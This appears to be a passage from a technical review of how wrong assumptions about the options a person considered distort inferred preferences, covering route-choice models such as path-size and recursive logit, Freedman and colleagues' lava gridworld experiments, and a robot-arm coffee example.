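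When each pair has few comparisons, choices involving a clone also provide evidence about the answer it resembles. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore require robustness to clones only for representative datasets.

Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted method approximates the standard fit to a dataset that covers the whole space S evenly. The method therefore counts volume in the feature space instead of sampled answers, and much of that volume may correspond to no sensible answer. Halpern and colleagues write that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but has to specify when two answers count as close. As with LESS, poor features can make different answers, such as "Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize" and "Oppenheimer never won a Nobel Prize", look like copies.

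Maximal lotteries, another method in the review, need no measure of distance. The developer looks for a probability distribution over answers that does at least as well, on average, as any other distribution when raters compare the two. In the dinner example, the method always selects curry, however many salads there are, because 70% of raters prefer curry to each alternative. Exact duplicates never affect the method, but when majority preferences form a cycle, approximate duplicates can change the chosen distribution, even if they are arbitrarily close to the original.

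## Drivers choosing among overlapping roads

A GPS record of a car journey contains only the route the driver took. The analyst has to guess which other routes the driver considered, whereas a developer who collects comparisons of language-model answers knows which answers each rater saw. Most of the candidate routes also share some roads, so transport researchers face wrong choice sets and near-duplicates in the same data. They mainly want to predict traffic, but their models also estimate what drivers care about, such as how much extra time they would accept to avoid a speed bump.

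### The path-size correction

Transport researchers call the Boltzmann model the multinomial logit. In 1996, Cascetta and colleagues adapted it to roads with C-logit, which lowers the reward of each route according to its overlap with the other routes in the choice set. Frejinger (2008), in *Route Choice Analysis*, notes that they offered three formulas for the overlap and no guidance on which to use. This prompted Ben-Akiva, Ramming and Bierlaire to propose the path-size logit in papers of 1998 and 1999. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) calls it arguably the most commonly used route choice model. With β absorbed into the reward, it is

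The path-size logit model lowers the probability of routes that share road segments with other routes in the choice set. A driver chooses route i from the set C with probability P(i | C) ∝ exp(r(i)) × PS(i)^γ, where r(i) is the route's utility and γ > 0 sets the strength of the overlap correction. The path size is PS(i) = Σ (Lₐ / Lᵢ) × (1 / Nₐ), where the sum runs over the road segments a of route i, Lₐ is the length of the segment, Lᵢ is the length of the route, and Nₐ is the number of routes in C that use the segment. PS(i) equals 1 if the route shares no segments with other routes, and it falls as more of the route is shared.

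Here Lₐ is the length of segment a, Lᵢ is the length of the whole route, and Nₐ is the number of routes in C that use the segment. A route that shares no road with any other has a path size of 1. A route that shares half its length with one other route has a path size of 0.75, because the shared half is weighted by 1/2. Three identical routes each have a path size of 1/3.

Suppose a driver chooses among those three routes and one separate route, all equally good. The separate route gets a probability of 1/2 when the path-size coefficient γ is 1, as under LESS, and 1/4 when γ is 0, as under the Boltzmann model.

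The two corrections measure similarity differently. LESS needs a list of features and a bandwidth, whereas path size needs only a map. But path size counts only shared roads, so it treats two parallel streets one block apart as unrelated, even if a driver thinks of them as the same way into town.

### Estimating the coefficient from journeys

A group of n identical routes has n^(1−γ) times the weight of a single route, so 1 − γ corresponds to the power in the nested logit. The route study's best estimate of that power is 0.24, which is equivalent to a γ of 0.76.

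Researchers disagree about whether to estimate γ, the coefficient on the path-size term. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire's formula has no coefficient, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1. Ramming argued that theory requires this value, but his estimate differed significantly from both 0 and 1. Frejinger derives the path-size term from a theory of grouped alternatives and concludes that γ should be positive but need not be 1. *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) sets γ to 1 and so assumes the full correction. Estimating γ would test whether drivers group overlapping routes at all.

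Frejinger estimated γ on two datasets and got very different results. For 780 long-distance car trips that people in Switzerland described in telephone interviews, γ was 1.04, with a standard error of 0.13. For 2,978 trips recorded by GPS devices in 24 cars in the Swedish city of Borlänge, γ was −0.28, with a standard error of 0.07. In the example with three identical routes, the separate route gets 51% of choices with the Swiss value and 20% with the Borlänge value, which is less than it gets under the Boltzmann model.

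A negative γ means that drivers favoured overlapping routes. Frejinger suggests that they may like being able to switch to another route on the way. If so, overlap is part of what they want, and a route planner should take it into account. A positive γ is usually taken to mean that drivers do not care about overlap and that the term only stops the model from counting near-duplicates separately. Multiplying a route's weight by PS^γ is the same as adding γ ln PS to its reward, so the estimate of γ combines drivers' preferences about overlap with the correction for near-duplicates, and the formula cannot separate them.

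Frejinger's other explanation is that the negative value comes from the choice sets, which a computer had generated.

### Generating candidate routes

The Borlänge network has 7,459 one-way links, too many to list every route. Frejinger therefore used link elimination, in which a program finds the shortest route, deletes one of its links, finds the shortest route in what remains, and repeats this for every link of the original route. She ran it once with routes measured by travel time and once by length divided by the number of lanes. The resulting lists had between 2 and 43 routes, and most had fewer than 15.

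Many of these routes are small detours around the shortest one, so high overlap partly indicates that a route stays close to the shortest. If drivers prefer such routes for reasons not captured by the other features, the estimated effect of overlap will include that preference.

Other generators penalize links already used, draw link costs at random, or search for all routes that satisfy certain limits on detours and similarity. *The impact of complexity in the built environment on vehicular routing behavior* (2024), a study of taxis in Beijing, takes candidates from the routes of other taxis. It adds a route only if its similarity to those already on the list is below 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical. This removes most near-duplicates before the analyst fits a model, although the study still applies a path-size correction.

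Researchers often judge a route generator by how many observed routes it finds. In Borlänge, link elimination found all the observed routes for 80% of origin-destination pairs and none for the other 20%. Ramming's best result was 84%, which he reached by combining every generator he had tested. Frejinger points out that this measure does not detect missing alternatives, because a list containing only the chosen route would score perfectly. Asking travellers does not solve the problem either. In one survey of trips using several modes of transport, people named an average of only 2.8 routes they had not taken.

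Under the Boltzmann model, leaving routes off the list can do little harm because of IIA. With enough trips, the analyst can still recover the reward by using only trips whose chosen route is on the list, as long as the list does not depend on which route the driver chose.

Frejinger instead added the missing observed routes to the lists, which makes the lists depend on the choices and breaks McFadden's condition for sampled choice sets. If the driver had taken one of the generated routes, the missing route would not have been on the list. McFadden's formula would therefore give the added route a probability of 1 under every θ, so the trip should provide no information about the reward, but the ordinary formula treats it as evidence. Frejinger expects the added routes to overlap little with the others, so including them probably pushed γ upwards and is unlikely to explain why it was negative.

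Adding routes that nobody would take causes a different problem. Such routes have almost no weight in the Boltzmann model, but in the path-size logit they still count towards Nₐ. Suppose a driver has two equally good 10 km routes with no road in common, so each has a probability of 50%. If the generator adds nine very long detours that all share the same 6 km of one route, that route's path size falls from 1 to 0.46 and its probability to 32%. Duncan (2021) describes this as a general problem with the path-size logit, because road networks contain many very long routes.

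Ramming tried to reduce the effect of long detours by letting route j count towards Nₐ with a weight of (Lᵢ / Lⱼ)^φ instead of 1. With φ at 14, the value that fitted best in a study of trips with several modes of transport, a detour twice as long has almost no effect. However, very high values of φ make path sizes unstable. In an example based on Frejinger's, routes of 10, 10.1 and 12 km share their first 6 km. With φ at 3,000, the shortest route has a path size of 1 and the next only 0.41, though their lengths differ by 1%. With φ at 14, the path sizes are 0.71 and 0.67.

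Removing unrealistic routes in advance also has a drawback. *A bounded path size route choice model excluding unrealistic routes* argues that routes are then selected by different criteria from those used to predict choices among them.

### Simulated drivers on a small network

In *Impact of Route Choice Set on Route Choice Probabilities*, Bliemer and Bovy (2008) tested how much predictions depend on the set of routes given to a model. They simulated trips on a small artificial network, varied the size and composition of the route sets, and compared several well-known models. For most of the models, the predicted probabilities of individual routes were not robust to these changes. Prato (2012) argues in *Meta-analysis of choice set generation effects on route choice model estimates* that the network, which had only 12 possible routes, was too small to assess the methods that generate route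 sets.

Frejinger tested the effect on the inferred reward in a larger network, with 64 links and 170 possible routes, few enough to list. She simulated 3,000 choices from a path-size logit with a γ of 1 and weights of −0.3 on length and −0.1 on each speed bump. She then gave the learner each choice with a sample of about ten routes. She drew the sample using a random walk that favoured short routes, and calculated the probability of drawing each route to apply McFadden's correction. She fitted the model with and without this correction, and computed path size over either the sample or all 170 routes.

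| McFadden's correction | Routes used for path size | Inferred γ (true value 1) | Inferred weight on speed bumps (true value −0.10) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Sample | 1.94 | −1.91 | −6,660 |
| No | All 170 | −1.02 | −2.82 | −6,667 |
| Yes | Sample | 0.31 | −0.14 | −6,148 |
| Yes | All 170 | 1.02 | −0.10 | −5,934 |

The log-likelihood measures fit, and values closer to zero are better. Every model also estimated an overall scale, so the weights are relative to a weight on length fixed at −0.3. Without the correction, the model overestimated the importance of speed bumps relative to length by a factor of 19 to 28. This happened partly because most of the sampled routes were short. The chosen routes did not look short by comparison, so the model estimated that drivers cared little about length.

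McFadden's correction removes most of this error, but to recover γ the learner also has to compute path size over all the routes. The correction assumes that each route has the same weight in the sample as in the full set. This holds for the Boltzmann weight, which depends only on the route itself, but path size depends on the other routes, so computing it over a sample changes the weight.

*Sampling of Alternatives for Route Choice Modeling* (Frejinger and Bierlaire, 2007) reports an earlier version of this test, in which the scale also multiplied the correction. Computing path size over the sample gave an estimated weight of −0.23 on speed bumps, which differed significantly from the true value. Computing path size over all 170 routes again recovered every parameter.

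No analyst can list all the routes in a real city, so Frejinger also tried computing path size over part of the full set. When she added routes to that part at random, she needed about half of the 170 to recover all the parameters. She then generated one route through every link, a method that could work on a real network, and got lists of 57 routes on average. With these lists, the estimates of the scale and the weight on speed bumps were close to their true values, but the estimate of γ, 1.62, was not.

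Frejinger's model generated the simulated drivers' choices, and it made them depend on overlap among all 170 routes. The test therefore shows that a learner has to measure overlap over the same routes as the driver does. Real drivers may notice overlap only among the few routes they know, and Frejinger calls the assumption that they consider every route behaviourally questionable.

Prato's experiment allows for drivers who consider fewer routes. He used the same network and six route generators with five settings each, giving 30 ways to produce a choice set. He tested every pairing of a method for producing the simulated drivers' set with a method for producing the set the learner assumed, 900 combinations in all. He dropped trips whose chosen route was missing from the learner's set. Prato recommends generators that draw routes at random with moderate variation, and a correction for unequal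 sampling probabilities.

### A model that allows every route

Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, avoid generating a list. In their model, the recursive logit, the driver chooses one link at a time. Let r(a | k) be the reward for turning from link k onto link a, and V(k) the value of being on link k. The value at the destination is 0, and elsewhere it follows the soft Bellman equation:

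V(k) = ln Σ exp(r(a | k) + V(a)), where the sum runs over the links a that leave k.

The driver turns onto a with probability exp(r(a | k) + V(a)) / exp(V(k)). To get the probability of a route, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of its turns. Each exp(V(a)) in a numerator then cancels with the next denominator, leaving

P(route) = exp(total reward of the route) / exp(V(start)).

This is the Boltzmann model whose normaliser, exp(V(start)), sums over every route to the destination. Substituting z = exp(V) turns the equation for V into a linear system, z(k) = Σ exp(r(a | k)) z(a), which a computer can solve without listing routes.

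The sum includes routes that circle a block any number of times. If each lap lowers the reward by 2, the routes with laps together have about 16% of the direct route's weight. If laps lower the reward too little, the sum is infinite and the model can't assign probabilities.

Computer scientists reached the same model independently. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) explains that the recursive logit is equivalent to the maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes in 2008. The methods differ only in how they calculate the values, which Ziebart and colleagues approximate.

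Both models therefore have the IIA property and mishandle duplicates in the same way. For example, if one route goes left and three equally good ones go right, they predict that only a quarter of drivers will go left. Zimmermann and Frejinger say that the recursive logit solves the choice set problem but not the problem of similar routes.

Several extensions address the second problem. Fosgerau and colleagues add a feature called link size, which plays a similar role to path size. *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015) allows the scale of the randomness to differ from link to link. If this scale is μ where the three routes on the right divide, and 1 at the first turn, the right side is worth only μ ln 3 more than a single route, instead of ln 3, which has the same effect as a path-size coefficient of 1 − μ. *A Recursive Logit Model with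 Choice Aversion* (2020) instead adds a penalty for the number of options at each junction. A penalty of ln 3 where the three routes divide would restore the even split, but it would also apply if the three roads led through quite different places.

These extensions can be slow to estimate. Zimmermann and Frejinger list a study of cyclists on a network of 42,384 links in which the plain recursive logit took one hour to estimate and the nested version took 336 hours.

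*A perturbed utility route choice model* (2021) also avoids listing routes, but takes a different approach. In its model, routes are closer substitutes the more they overlap. The paper fits the model to a large set of GPS traces from Copenhagen.

Prato objects to models that include every route. He argues that forming a list of options and choosing from it are separate mental processes, and cites a study that found that some of the routes in such models are unrealistic. Including routes that drivers never considered can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose drivers know a 10 km route and an 11 km route and take the shorter one 73% of the time, as the Boltzmann model predicts if each kilometre lowers the reward by 1. If a learner also includes 20 routes of 13 km, it needs a larger penalty per kilometre to fit the fact that nobody takes them. Its best fit is 1.94, almost twice the true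 value.

### Fit and inferred preferences in Borlänge

Frejinger compared several models on the Borlänge trips, using the same generated choice sets for all of them. Some models included shared-road terms, which are random preferences for the main roads through the city. A driver who likes one of these roads for unobserved reasons will like every route that uses it, so those routes are correlated. In the table, the typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the chosen routes. It would be 19.0% if every route in a choice set were given equal probability. This column and the two columns of times are simple calculations from Frejinger's estimates.

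| Model | Log-likelihood | Typical probability of the chosen route | Extra time accepted to avoid a speed bump | Extra time accepted to avoid a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | −4,186 | 24.5% | 25 s | 40 s |
| Path-size logit | −4,175 | 24.6% | 35 s | 48 s |
| Shared-road terms | −4,166 | 24.7% | 17 s | 34 s |
| Path size and shared-road terms | −4,142 | 24.9% | 31 s | 46 s |

The path-size logit fits significantly better than the plain logit, and adding shared-road terms improves the fit further. But with almost 3,000 trips, even a small improvement is statistically significant. The typical probability assigned to the route a driver actually took rises by less than half a percentage point from the worst model to the best.

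Frejinger also fitted the models to 80% of the pairs of origins and destinations and predicted the trips for the rest, repeating this for five splits. The plain and path-size logits predicted about equally well. The model with only shared-road terms predicted better than both in every split. Adding path size to that model improved its predictions in four splits, but in the other it made them worse than the plain logit's.

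The inferred preferences differ much more than the predictions. The path-size logit implies that drivers would accept 35 extra seconds to avoid a speed bump, twice as many as in the model with shared-road terms, though the two models' typical probabilities differ by about 0.1 percentage points. Frejinger describes the weights on time, turns and speed bumps as stable across the models that include path size, and the larger differences appear when she leaves it out. The speed bump estimates are imprecise, each with a standard error of about a third of the weight or more. But all four models used the same trips and lists, so the differences between them come from their treatment of overlap.

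Better predictions on new trips are evidence that a model describes how drivers choose on this network. They are weaker evidence of how much drivers weigh a minute or a kilometre, because a model can predict almost as well with quite different weights. Features often vary together across routes, so an error in one weight can partly offset an error in another. If the city removed its speed bumps, the features would no longer vary together in the same way, and models that gave similar predictions for existing traffic could give different ones.

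Fit is even less useful for choosing between assumed choice sets. A model that guesses at random gives the chosen route a 50% probability when the list has two routes and 2% when it has 43. Frejinger therefore warns that the usual likelihood tests cannot compare the same model across different lists. A higher likelihood may only mean that the generator produced fewer plausible alternatives.

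## Lava gridworlds with five kinds of wrong choice set

Nobody knew which routes Frejinger's drivers had considered. Freedman and colleagues instead used a simulation in which they set both the options the person considered and the options the learner assumed, so they could measure how much reward the learner lost because the two sets differed. With some kinds of difference, the learner lost almost no reward on average, but another kind occasionally made it infer the opposite of the true reward.

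### Five classes of error

The classification depends on how the two sets overlap and which of them contain the best option, the one with the highest true reward across both sets. A class code starts with A if both sets contain the best option, and with B if only the assumed set does. The number that follows is 1 if the assumed choice set is a subset of the person's set, 2 if it is a superset, and 3 if the sets overlap but each has options that the other lacks.

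For example, suppose a shopper wants as many peanuts as possible. All packs cost the same, and she buys the heaviest one she considers.

- A1: The learner leaves out options she considered but includes the best one. She considers packs of 100, 200 and 300 g, and the learner assumes only the 200 g and 300 g packs.
- A2: The learner includes everything she considered and adds options that are no better. She considers the 200 g and 300 g packs, and the learner adds the 100 g pack.
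- A3: Each set has an option that the other lacks, and both contain the best one. She considers the 100 g and 300 g packs, and the learner assumes 200 g and 300 g.
- B2: The learner includes everything she considered and adds something better. She considers the 100 g and 200 g packs, and the learner adds the 300 g pack.
- B3: Each set has an option that the other lacks, and only the assumed set contains the best one. She considers the 100 g and 200 g packs, and the learner assumes 200 g and 300 g.

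The learner must infer whether she wants more peanuts or fewer. Each extra 100 g raises the reward by 1 under the true θ and lowers it by 1 under the alternative. A learner that starts with even odds and applies the Boltzmann model with β = 1 reaches the following posteriors.

| Class | Pack she buys | Posterior on the true θ with her set | Posterior on the true θ with the assumed set |
|---|---|---|---|
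| A1 | 300 g | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| A2 | 300 g | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| A3 | 300 g | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| B2 | 200 g | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| B3 | 200 g | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A Boltzmann learner treats every unchosen option in the assumed set as rejected. In the A classes, the learner is wrong about which options the person saw, but it is still right that she prefers what she chose, because she would have rejected all the others. In the B classes, the learner treats the 300 g pack as rejected, although she would have bought it if she had noticed it.

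This difference limits how strongly a single choice can count against the true θ in the A classes. The chosen option is the best in the assumed set, so its probability under the true θ is at least 1/n, where n is the number of options in that set. The odds of the true θ against any rival can therefore fall by at most a factor of n. The B classes have no such limit, because a much better option that she overlooked can make her choice extremely improbable under the true θ.

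There is no class B1, because its two conditions contradict each other. The best option would have to be in the assumed set but not in the person's set, and every option in the assumed set would also have to be in the person's set.

Freedman and colleagues also exclude choices from outside the assumed set. The learner would notice from such a choice that its assumed set is wrong, and they argue that it should then fall back on a safe baseline behaviour. They also leave out cases in which only the person's set contains the best option, because their simulated person always picks the best option she has and would immediately reveal the error.

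Because real people make mistakes, the learner may not detect that its choice set is wrong. If the shopper considers all three packs but absent-mindedly takes the 200 g one, the choice looks normal to a learner that assumes only the 100 g and 200 g packs. None of the five classes covers this case. Discarding the model is also hard in practice when people often make choices it treats as impossible, as they did with Frejinger's generated route lists.

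### Grids, paths and regret

Freedman and colleagues used four 20-by-20 grids. Each square has a lava value between 0 and 1, and the square in the lower-right corner is the goal. A robot starts in the upper-left corner and moves one square at a time, including diagonally, until it reaches the goal or has taken 35 steps. The quickest path runs down the diagonal and takes 19 steps.

The reward of a path depends on how much lava it crosses, how many steps it takes and whether it reaches the goal. Lava and steps both have negative weights in the true reward, and reaching the goal is worth 2. The learner knows the value of the goal but not the other two weights. Its prior is uniform over weights that lie on a circle, so it starts out ignorant of their signs and of their relative size. (The paper describes the circle as the points where the two weights add up to 1. That would be a straight line,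 and the true weights are both negative, so it presumably means their squares.)

For each grid, Freedman and colleagues built a master set of all paths that are optimal for at least one θ in the prior. They drew the person's choice set and the assumed choice set at random from this master set. They generated six valid pairs per grid for each of the five classes, which gave 24 runs per class.

Each run had the same steps:

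1. The simulated person picked the path with the highest true reward in her set.
2. The learner computed one posterior from this path using her set and another using the assumed set, both with the Boltzmann model.
3. For each posterior, the learner averaged the weights and planned the best path for the averaged reward.
4. Freedman and colleagues scored both planned paths with the true reward.

Regret is the score of the path planned with the correct set minus the score of the path planned with the assumed set. The baseline is therefore the path of a learner that saw the same demonstration, not the best path in the grid. Regret can be negative because the wrong set sometimes leads to the better path.

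The baseline learner's model is also wrong, because it allows for slips and the simulated person never makes any. Both learners share this error, so the comparison isolates the effect of the choice set. But the learner with the correct set is not guaranteed to do best, even on average.

### Regret in the five classes

The paper reports means and standard deviations of regret. The standard errors below are those standard deviations divided by the square root of 24.

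| Class | Mean regret | Standard error | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | – |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.10 | – |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.12 | 1.17 |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.13 | 1.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 1.30 | 24.73 |

The median regret was zero in every class. Freedman and colleagues conclude that a wrong choice set often does not shift the posterior enough to change the planned path. The planning step probably contributes, because a path stays optimal over a range of rewards and averaging the weights hides many differences between posteriors. If a posterior is spread evenly around the circle, for example, the average weights on lava and steps are both zero, and the learner heads for the goal.

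None of the five means is significantly different from zero at the 5% level, which would require a distance of about two standard errors. B2 comes closest, at 1.7 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.50. The interval for B3 runs from −0.6 to 4.8, so the experiment does not establish that its mean regret is positive, or that it is higher than that of B2. The real uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals show, because the six runs in a grid share a layout.

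One of the 24 B3 runs had a regret of 24.7, which is half of the B3 total. Without it, the mean would drop from 2.06 to 1.07. The standard deviation is so large that at least one other run must have had a regret above 11, so two runs account for at least 36 of the 49 points in the total. A regret of 24.7 is more than twelve times the reward for reaching the goal and fifteen times the highest regret in B2. The B3 result is therefore best read as a small chance of a very large loss. Another 24 runs could easily give a mean of 0.5 or 4, depending on how many such cases the random draw included.

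### Confidence in the inferred reward

Freedman and colleagues also measured how sure the learner became, using the entropy of its posterior, which is higher when the posterior is more spread out. They subtracted the entropy under the assumed set from the entropy under the correct set, so a positive entropy change means the wrong set made the learner overconfident.

The mean entropy change was 0.256 for A1 and −0.256 for A2, each with a standard error of 0.05, so both clearly differ from zero. A change of 0.256 is like cutting the number of equally likely rewards by 16% if entropy is in bits, or by 23% if it is in nats, which use natural logarithms. The median was also positive for A3 and negative for B2. The middle half of the B3 results overlapped with that of every other class, so B3 had no clear tendency.

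In these figures, leaving out options makes the learner too confident and adding them makes it too cautious. The peanut example shows the reverse, since the learner in the A1 row ends with 0.73 when 0.88 is correct. The effect depends on which option is missing. Suppose the shopper considers packs of 200, 280 and 300 g and buys the largest. The correct posterior on the true θ is 0.69, but a learner that leaves out the 280 g pack gets 0.73. Omitting an option similar to the chosen one raises confidence here, while omitting a very different one lowers it.

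The overconfidence in A1 would thus make sense if most of the omitted paths resembled the chosen path, but Freedman and colleagues did not examine whether they did. The overconfidence also depends on β, whose value they do not report. In the limit of very large β, each additional option can only rule out rewards, so omitting options can never make a learner overconfident.

The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other to four decimal places, including the standard deviations and the quartiles. Independent random draws would not agree so closely. The two classes evidently used the same 24 pairs of sets with the roles exchanged, so the A2 results are not separate evidence from the A1 results.

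### Why swapped pairs cancel out

Exchanging the two sets turns an A1 error into an A2 error. Freedman and colleagues use this to prove that, under certain conditions, the expected regret from a wrong choice set is exactly zero. The theorem has three premises that do the work:

1. Any two sets X and Y are as likely to occur with X as the person's set and Y as the assumed set as they are the other way round.
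2. The person would pick the same option, c, from X as from Y.
3. The learner uses the same prior, the same β and the same method of planning, whichever set it assumes.

Write R(X, c) for the true reward that the learner earns after it sees the choice c and assumes the set X. By the third premise, this number depends only on X and c, once the grid and the true reward are fixed. If the person has X and the learner assumes Y, then

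regret = R(X, c) − R(Y, c).

Now exchange the sets, so that the person has Y and the learner assumes X. By the second premise the learner still sees c, and

regret = R(Y, c) − R(X, c).

The two amounts add up to zero. The two situations are equally likely by the first premise, so they cancel in the average. Every pair of sets cancels with its own exchange in this way, so the whole average is zero.

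The second premise fails for the B classes. If we exchange the sets in the B2 example, the shopper considers all three packs and buys the 300 g one, while the learner assumes the shopper considers only the 100 g and 200 g packs. The observed choice is now different and is impossible under the learner's assumed set, so the experiment would exclude the run. No B2 or B3 error has a counterpart that could offset it.

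In the A classes the person picks the best option from either set, so the second premise holds. The theorem therefore applies to A1 and A2 pooled. It also applies to A3 alone, because swapping the sets in an A3 pair gives another A3 pair. The measured mean of −0.001 for A3 fits the prediction, although the standard error of 0.12 means that other values are also plausible.

Freedman and colleagues add that the same proof works for entropy change. Entropy change should therefore average zero in A3 too, but they report a positive median and a tendency towards overconfidence. The mean could be zero even with a positive median, and 24 runs may deviate by chance. The random draw may also have favoured assumed sets of a certain size, which would break the first premise.

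A single error can still do harm under the theorem. Regret in A1 had a standard deviation of 0.49, more than ten times its mean. Every run in which the wrong set hurt has a matching run in A2 in which it helped by the same amount, but a learner that makes only A1 errors doesn't get that benefit. In practice, the person and the learner would also rarely overlook options equally often, because roboticists usually let the assumed set contain every motion the robot can make, and people seldom consider more options than that.

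A false belief about the choice set can help because membership of the A classes depends on the true reward, which the learner does not know. The experimenter selects cases in which the chosen path is better than every other path in both sets, so any path that the learner wrongly adds is one that the person would have rejected. The person never made that comparison, but the learner still assumes the correct result. The learner cannot select these cases itself, and it cannot tell an A2 error from a B2 error.

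### When the learner infers the opposite reward

The very large losses in B3 occur because the path the person chose can be the worst one in the assumed set. A learner that assumes this choice is near-optimal then looks for rewards that rank the path at the top. If reversing the signs of the weights reverses the ranking of the paths, the opposite of the true reward fits the choice better than the true reward does.

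Freedman and colleagues show how this happens with a person who has only two paths, both poor, and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. They then compare two learners that see this choice.

The B2 learner assumes a choice set containing both of her paths and a few others. Some of the others are shorter than the path she chose and cross the same amount of lava, so the learner concludes that she likes long paths, which gives the weight on path length the wrong sign. It still infers correctly that she dislikes lava.

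The B3 learner assumes a choice set in which her path is the longest and crosses the most lava. The most probable reward under its posterior has positive weights on lava and on the number of steps, though both true weights are negative. A robot that maximises such a reward will seek out lava and take as long as it can.

The two learners differ in whether their assumed sets include the path she rejected. That path was worse than her choice, so her rejecting it is evidence for the true reward. A B2 learner's set includes every option she considered, so if she considered at least two, it includes something worse than her choice (ignoring ties). In the A classes her choice is the best option, so a learner whose set includes any worse alternative cannot mistake the worst option for the best. Only in B3 can the learner's set omit every option she rejected while including options better than her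 choice.

The exception is a person who considered only one option. The shopper who noticed only the flashy pack is a B2 case, because the robot's set contained her pack and a better one. She had rejected nothing, so no true comparison could offset the false one, and the robot's conclusion was as wrong as in the worst B3 cases.

A B2 error can also reverse the inferred reward when the chosen option is not the worst in the assumed set. In the peanut example, suppose a shopper considers the 100 g and 200 g packs and buys the larger. If the learner assumes packs of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 g, its posterior on the true θ is 0.12, lower than the 0.27 in the B3 example. The shopper did reject the 100 g pack, but the learner also infers three false rejections, which outweigh the true one. The definition of B2 allows extreme reversals, but the highest regret among the 24 B2 runs was 1.64, so they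 either did not occur there or did not change the planned path much.

### A person who considers only paths to the goal

In all these runs, the simulated person overlooked paths at random. Freedman and colleagues also tried a fifth grid, in which she considered only paths that finish on the goal square, because people take the word "goal" to mean the place where a path ends. The learner treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that she had considered every path that was optimal for some θ, whether or not it reached the goal.

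The two sets differed by one path, which avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. The person never considered this path, so she demonstrated a long one that crossed some lava to reach the goal. The learner concluded that she had seen the lava-free path and preferred the one she demonstrated. This is a B2 error in the classification, because she overlooked a single option that was better than the one she chose.

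The regret was 0.666, about three times the average for random B2 errors, and the entropy change was −0.614. The learner was wrong and also more uncertain than it should have been. The extra uncertainty is equivalent to having 53% too many equally likely rewards if entropy is measured in bits, or 85% too many if it is measured in nats.

The result comes from one grid that Freedman and colleagues designed to illustrate the bias, so it does not measure how common or harmful such biases are. But it shows that a sensible reading of a single word can be enough to put a person and a learner in different classes of problem. Unlike a random error, that reading would recur in every grid, so more demonstrations would not help.

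### Is a large assumed set safer?

Freedman and colleagues suggest, based on these results, that a designer who is unsure of the choice set should assume a large one. A larger set is more likely to contain everything the person considered, which makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. They say that regret in A2 tends to be negative, meaning that the error helps.

The argument about B3 is stronger than the one about A2. In the peanut example, a learner that assumes the shopper chose between the 200 g and 300 g packs gives the true θ a probability of 0.27 after she buys 200 g. Adding the 100 g pack, which she did reject, to the assumed set turns the B3 error into a B2 error and raises the probability to 0.50. The benefit of A2 is doubtful because the mean of −0.04 has a standard error of 0.10, so the true effect could as well be a small loss.

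Enlarging the set can also do harm, because it may add better options that the person never considered. Adding the 400 g and 500 g packs as well lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.12. The same step can move a learner from A2 to B2. If the shopper considers the 200 g and 300 g packs, a learner that adds the 100 g pack makes a helpful error. If it then adds the 400 g pack, the best option in the set is one she never considered. Whatever the size of the set, adding options is safe, in the sense that the implied preferences are true, only if she would have rejected them.

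The experiment cannot settle the matter because it fixed the class first and then drew sets to fit it. It measured the regret from an error within each class, but not how often a larger assumed set would lead to each class. A direct test would hold the person's set fixed, enlarge the assumed set step by step, and average the regret over all the resulting classes. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice for robots whose users cannot demonstrate everything they would like to.

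Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could look for choices that seem unrealistic given the set it assumes, and ask the person which options she had. This might work in the worst B3 case, because it would be odd to demonstrate a path that is longer and crosses more lava than every alternative. But the robot would need some prior idea of what people want. With a uniform prior over the circle of weights, liking lava is as plausible as disliking it, so the choice would not look suspicious.

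They name the random choice sets as their main limitation, since people do not overlook options at random, and they call for tests with real human biases and in more complex environments. Their experiments also cover only demonstrations, although the classification applies to other kinds of feedback. The master set contains only paths that are optimal for some reward in the prior, so the learner can always find a reward under which the person's choice looks good. Real demonstrations include clumsy paths that are poor under any sensible reward, and these might reveal to the learner that its assumed set is wrong.

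Two years after the gridworld study, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cited it and observed that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications, but that there had not been much research on the consequences.

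## People who cannot show a robot what they want

Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who overlooked some of her options. Someone who steers an assistive robot arm with a joystick may instead know exactly what she wants but be unable to demonstrate it. The Boltzmann formula treats a motion she could not perform the same as one she considered and rejected. Studying this case led Jonnavittula and Losey to recommend a small assumed choice set, whereas Freedman and colleagues recommend a large one.

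### Spilled coffee

In Jonnavittula and Losey's example, a user teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. An expert could coordinate the joints to keep the cup level, but this user spills at least 75% of the coffee however hard she tries. The learner starts with two equally likely rewards, one for keeping the cup upright and one for spilling. It assumes that she could have shown any motion, from spilling nothing to emptying the cup. Her demonstration spills more than most of those motions, so for every β above zero the learner infers that she wants the coffee spilled.

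Suppose the learner's model includes motions that spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee. Spilling the whole cup lowers the reward by 1 if she wants the cup upright and raises it by 1 if she wants a spill. With β at 5, one demonstration of the 75% motion gives a probability of 0.92 that she wants a spill. After three such demonstrations, the odds that she wants a spill are about 1,800 to 1. If the model included only the motions she can make, 75% and 100%, one demonstration would instead give a probability of 0.78 that she wants the cup upright.

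### Four propositions about wrong choice sets

Jonnavittula and Losey analyse the problem in the limit of very large β, where the person always picks the best option she has. They also assume that the learner's set contains her choice and that no two options have the same reward. The probability of her choice is then 1 for any reward that ranks it first in the learner's set and 0 for any other.

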